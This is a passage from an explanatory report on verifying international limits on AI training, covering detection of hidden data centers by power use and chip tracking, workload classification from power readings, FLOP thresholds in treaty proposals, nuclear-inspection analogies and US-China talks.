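Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining the two methods, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power. This would help least with data centers that run banking or video services, because they have both a steady load and visible cooling. Inspectors would need to know which chips were inside to tell those data centers from AI sites.

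### Chips without a known address

Chip sales give a separate estimate of how much compute could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

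Of the other 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to unnamed Chinese customers. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents would need about 1 GW, roughly the power of the largest known sites, so they would be hard to hide in one place. They would fill a hundred sites of 10 MW if they were spread out.

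The true number may be higher because Epoch AI does not count smuggled chips in China's share. The smuggled Nvidia chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate could add about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although some may have arrived after the period Epoch AI's total covers.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips, but not which building they are in or who uses them. Epoch AI's separate list of data centers covers roughly half of the world's AI compute, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Most of the rest is probably not hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and says it misses many below 100 MW. But its experience shows that finding data centers takes a long time, even when most owners aren't hiding them.

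### From site size to compute thresholds

Rules usually limit FLOP rather than megawatts, so the important quantity is the number of FLOP an undetected site could perform. With the same chips and 40% utilisation as in the earlier 1 GW example, a 10 MW site performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

| Training run | 100 kW site | 1 MW site | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
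| 10^24 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 790 years | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

If inspectors can find every site above 10 MW, they can enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because the largest site they could miss would need about eight years to break it. A limit of 10^26 FLOP is less secure, because a 10 MW site could break it in 289 days, and a patient developer might accept that wait. Breaking it in 100 days would take a 29 MW site, which inspectors would probably find.

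Power use is too coarse a measure to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP, since a site drawing just under 10 MW could exceed it in about a month. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above that threshold. According to Ansari, the EU relies on developers to report their own compute, so it does not depend on finding hidden sites. Rivals could not rely on such reports in an agreement with each other. A 1 MW site could reach 10^24 FLOP in only 29 days, and inspectors would have to distinguish it from hotels and cold stores. Treaty proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so power use would be good evidence of violations at the higher limits and nearly worthless at the lower ones.

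The times in the table will shrink as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site there has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. That would raise compute per megawatt from about 840 H100-equivalents to 2,290. At the 2028 figure, a 10 MW site would take about three and a half years to perform 10^27 FLOP instead of eight. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, that time will fall below one year about six years from now. Training on 8-bit numbers would nearly halve all the times in the table. A developer could also divide a run among several small sites, with some loss of speed or quality. A power limit that works today would therefore have to fall over time, towards sizes that satellites can't distinguish.

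### Power readings at a declared site

Inspectors could install their own meters at a site that its owner has declared. They could most easily confirm that the chips are off, because a chip without power can't compute. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which operators switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors continuously check that it stays off.

It is harder to tell what running chips are doing. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for recognising AI training, but the study behind that figure tested only whether software could identify which kind of AI model a computing job involved. Ansari cites *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which says only that the classifiers distinguished "AI workloads" across ten model architectures. That paper's source is *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues,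 2022), which used 3,430 jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The software used seven readings from each GPU, including power, temperature and memory use, but no network data.

Every job in the sample involved AI, so the study could not show whether software can tell AI training from a climate simulation. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the jobs as training runs, so the study did not test whether software can tell training from inference either. The models were small by today's standards and ran on Nvidia V100 chips, which are several generations old. The reported accuracy may also be too high, because Weiss and colleagues divided 19,481 GPU recordings between a training set and a test set, apparently without keeping recordings from the same job together. The software may therefore have seen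 part of a job before it was tested on the rest.

More recent studies test whether inspectors could tell AI training from other computing. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second from sensors built into the chips during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other runs. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the work. The method also depends on the operator being unable to falsify the readings, which would require protections that today's chips lack.

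Inspectors could measure a chip's power use with their own sensors instead of trusting the chip's. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their software used five seconds of readings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that inference lacks. But the researchers tested only one chip, and inspectors would need physical access to the servers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from one H200 to check whether a chip is running the work its operator declared.

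One meter for a whole building would be much more practical than a probe on each of 100,000 chips. During training, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference doesn't have this rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center's power use and searched for the rhythm in five-minute samples. They detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if the operator didn't try to hide the training.

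At that rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. When the researchers also combined evidence from many samples, only three of 2,000 simulated honest sites set off an alarm within a day. The method needs at least two readings a second, far more than a utility needs for billing. Its main weakness is that the data are simulated. Other machines that cycle about once a second can also set off the alarm. An operator who tried to hide training could lower the detection rate, but would usually waste a lot of computing.

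The batteries that operators are installing to protect the grid from the power swings of AI training may make it harder for inspectors to detect training from a site's electricity use. The swings would be weaker where the site connects to the grid, so inspectors would need to put their meter closer to the servers.

Enforcing a compute threshold also requires inspectors to measure how much training took place, not just recognise it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that power readings alone set only a loose upper limit on how much computing could be hidden, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

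### Off-grid power and deliberate concealment

A data center that makes its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records. Off-grid power is no longer suspicious in itself, since some of the Stargate sites will rely on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends watching off-grid generation as well as the grid. It puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW, and a gas plant of that size is visible from above and usually needs a pipeline. On-site generators totaling 10 MW would attract much less attention.

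Deliberate concealment is a bigger problem because the 10 MW limit assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would use about 100 MW and could reach 10^27 FLOP in 289 days. If a determined government could hide one, inspectors could not enforce even the highest proposed limit by monitoring power use alone.

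Electricity use reveals less about smaller sites, so inspectors would need other evidence to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the records of companies that supply data center equipment, protecting whistleblowers and inspecting suspect sites. Power readings and satellite images could help inspectors choose which sites to visit. But smaller sites also buy less equipment and employ fewer people, so supplier records and whistleblowers would reveal less about them too.

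The most useful step might be to stop more chips from disappearing. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before it took effect. Each year without tracking adds to the number they would have to find.

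## Could an international agreement rest on limits on sites or power?

An international agreement could use the size and power supply of data centers to decide which ones inspectors visit, but a cap on power would be a poor limit on AI training. A cap high enough to keep today's AI services running would leave room for very large training runs, and better chips would allow more computation under the same cap every year. The main treaty proposals therefore limit FLOP and count chips.

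### What the proposals would limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. The most detailed on sites is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI explains that it chose FLOP as the unit because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips.

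Under the draft, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay in place under the same owners, while clusters below 1,000 would move into shared facilities. Hardware would have to stay off if inspectors could not verify its use.

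Power readings would be little help in finding the smaller clusters, since 16 H100-equivalents draw only about 16 kilowatts. The draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting and whistleblowers instead. Its deadline looks unrealistic given how long grid connections take. If a million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had to move, the receiving sites would need about 1 GW of spare power. Under the draft, governments might have to build more data center capacity first. Until then, inspectors could watch the chips in storage.

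Two other proposals would allow far larger runs. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP. Both would also cap processing speed, which comes closer to a limit on sites. The last column of the table converts each speed cap into power, at today's rate of about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

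| Proposal | Ban on training runs above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limit on speed (FLOP per second) | Power at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 | 10^22 | No ban, but monitoring above 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 kW |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 100 MW |

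A limit on computing speed makes a training ban easier to enforce. Running at 40% of top speed, a cluster at the 10^19 FLOP-per-second limit would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at the 10^20 limit would need 289 days. If the limits applied to whole sites, they would outlaw every large AI data center. Colossus 2 is 15 times the higher limit and about 150 times the lower one. Keep the Future Human would also cover inference, so companies could not keep these sites open just to answer users' requests.

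Koopmanschap and Barten list a fourth ban, at 10^25 FLOP, and attribute it to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). But that paper mentions the figure only as one that regulatory proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny. It proposes building limits into the chips, for example with counters that stop a chip after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence.

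The other four proposals don't specify a limit and focus on how to check whatever limit governments choose. They include *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six layers of verification. Some layers rely on the chips themselves, some on equipment outside them, such as network taps and power sensors, and some on people, including whistleblowers. A government that falsified its power readings would still have to get past the other layers.

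The limits differ so much because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found earlier proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Miotti had co-written the proposal for 10^21 FLOP, which is a millionth of the threshold for the ban in *A Narrow Path*.

### A cap on megawatts

None of the eight proposals caps the power that a site or country may use for AI, although five include monitoring of power consumption. Others may have proposed a cap, but the idea isn't part of the main debate.

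One advantage of a cap on each site's power is that inspectors could check it with a single meter at the substation, whoever made the chips, without seeing a company's code, models or customers. A 100 MW limit would also rule out today's largest sites, and training a 10^27 FLOP model at a single site would take most of a year.

But a developer could link ten 100 MW sites to reach a gigawatt again. To prevent that, the agreement would also have to restrict the connections between sites. MIRI's draft would allow bandwidth limits for purposes like this. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that such limits will work for long, because Google DeepMind has shown that training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

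A cap on a country's total AI power would remove the advantage of splitting a training run across sites, but it couldn't restrict training alone. Suppose the cap were 20 GW, about what the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw together. A training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 290 MW, or 1.5% of that. The cap would have to fall below 290 MW to prevent the run, which would shut down nearly all of the country's AI services. Inference already takes most of the world's AI compute, so any cap tight enough to restrict training would mostly hurt users.

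A power limit would also hurt ordinary computing, because many data centers hold AI chips alongside servers for banks, shops and hospitals. Governments could exempt those servers, but inspectors would then have to check which racks held which machines, and counting the AI chips would be more useful than metering the power.

The United States and China would also disagree about what counts as an equal cap. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system for the same work, so equal caps in megawatts would give the United States 2.3 times as much compute. China would ask for a higher cap, and the United States would object that China would keep the higher cap after its chips improved. Any cap would take away China's main advantage, its spare electricity.

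The cap would allow more compute each year even if nobody broke it. Chips do about 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, so the parties would have to cut the cap by 29% a year to hold compute constant. After five years without cuts, the same megawatts would supply 5.4 times as much compute. Training methods are also improving, and MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Together, the two trends cut the power needed by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Training that takes 100 MW today would take 24 MW in a year and under 6 MW in two, which is below the size that inspectors can reliably find.

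A FLOP limit has the same weakness, but it loosens only threefold a year because better chips don't affect it. MIRI's draft would restrict research on training methods and chip design, partly to slow progress in both.

The usual answer is to revise the limits regularly. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review would have member states meet at least once a year to reset the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it. Either country could therefore prevent a tighter limit from lasting longer than that. A treaty could instead lower a power cap automatically every year, but that would hurt countries that can't buy the newest chips, and China would be the first to object.

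Power would work better as a trigger for inspection than as a limit. The agreement could require governments to declare every AI site above 10 MW, install a meter and admit inspectors. There is a precedent for matching a rule to what others can check: the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The workload looks manageable, since Pilz and Heim's highest estimate was about 1,300 data centers of that size, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

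### How far the nuclear comparison goes

An appendix to Sastry and colleagues' paper on compute governance compares compute with uranium, as both are physical inputs that governments can detect, measure and withhold. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues for verifying AI through compute.

The comparison with nuclear material is weakest on quantity. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure will stay much the same because it depends on physics. The compute needed for a dangerous model is unknown and falling. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, whereas chips carry no such trace of past training runs. Inspectors of AI would have to watch the chips continuously or re-run the work that operators said they had done.

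The comparison with nuclear safeguards is strongest for hardware that should be off. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and inspectors could similarly seal the power supply to a row of chips. Ansari argues that a treaty needs equipment that reveals tampering, and that nobody should expect equipment that no state can defeat. A broken seal would be enough to start an investigation.

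Nuclear inspection also avoids the hardest political problem. An AI agreement would have to start with the United States and China, but they are among the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, which accept IAEA inspections only voluntarily and at sites they choose. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a closer model. For 13 years, each side could watch the gates of a former missile plant on the other's territory, weighing trucks and sometimes X-raying them, without going inside. At a data center, the same approach would mean monitoring power, heat and network traffic from outside. MIRI's draft says these would provide some clues, but inspectors would probably also need cameras or access inside.

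### Who would have to agree

The United States and China had about 90% of the advanced chips suitable for AI in 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, so a limit would do little unless both joined. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the two countries form the governing council, and each can veto its decisions. The draft estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. That may now be optimistic, since Graylin puts the gap at two or three months. A pause by both countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

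Tracking new chips would also require cooperation from the places that make them and their parts, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Taiwan is the most awkward case because China claims it. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and the draft suggests something similar for AI. The coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would be easier to form, but it couldn't limit training in China.

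Host states would matter because MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for the chips on its own territory. At Narvik, Norway would have to declare chips that a British company probably owns and Microsoft will probably use. A willing host could give inspectors visas, order the utility to hand over its records, send police into a building and cut the power if the operator refused to stop. An unwilling host could delay the visas or withhold the records. The draft also allows lighter checks at sites sensitive to national security, which gives every host a reason to describe its data centers as sensitive.

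US conditions on chip exports to the Gulf already give the supplier a form of oversight. G42 in the UAE, for example, accepted monitoring to US specifications without any treaty, because it wants to keep receiving chips.

An international inspector could borrow some of the methods used to enforce the US conditions, but probably not the system itself. Those conditions are meant to keep chips and computing time away from Chinese companies, and they set no limit on training. An international agreement would have to share monitoring data with China, the country the current arrangement is designed to exclude. Also, no one imposes such conditions on the United States, which has most of the largest sites. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If members got chips in return for accepting inspections, as that model suggests,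 the agreement would suit hosts such as the UAE and Malaysia, which have to import chips. It would have less influence over China as Chinese chip production grows.

### A few large sites or many small ones

Very large sites are the easiest to inspect. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Staffing those 99 sites the same way would take about 200 people. Inspecting most of the remaining compute would take far more people per chip.

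But governments could also use a list of large sites to choose targets. MIRI's draft counts this as an advantage, since governments could more easily disable a few known sites if one country broke the agreement. *Keep the Future Human* warns that governments afraid of losing an AI race might sabotage each other's training runs or attack chip factories. The UAE, where drones hit two Amazon data centers, is reportedly considering spreading its 5 GW campus across the country and putting some data centers underground.

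Splitting the UAE's 5 GW into ten 500 MW sites wouldn't hide it, because inspectors can reliably find sites as small as 10 MW. The UAE would need about 500 sites to get down to that size.

Underground sites are harder to monitor. Their heat still has to escape, so satellites would probably see the cooling equipment, but inspectors outside couldn't count the racks or easily cut the power. An agreement could let countries protect their data centers if they also let inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1991, when they agreed to exchange the locations and site plans of their strategic weapons and kept that information classified.

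### What the United States and China have discussed

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed limits on AI sites or power. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that both presidents had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI" and otherwise matches the American statement almost word for word.

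The passages on AI in the two statements mention neither electricity nor data centers. Energy came up at the summit as a trade matter, when China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

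The two presidents also view the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said at the summit that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*. They confirmed they would meet twice more in 2026, at international summits in China and the United States.

Siting could come up later if the talks continue. In MIRI's draft, the two countries build up to a treaty in stages. An early stage includes a secure channel between senior officials, much like the one announced in September, and yearly confidential reports on the locations and capacities of data centers running the most consequential AI systems. Satellites already show each government most of the other's largest sites, so the two could exchange lists of those sites without revealing much, and each could check the other's list against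 its own images.
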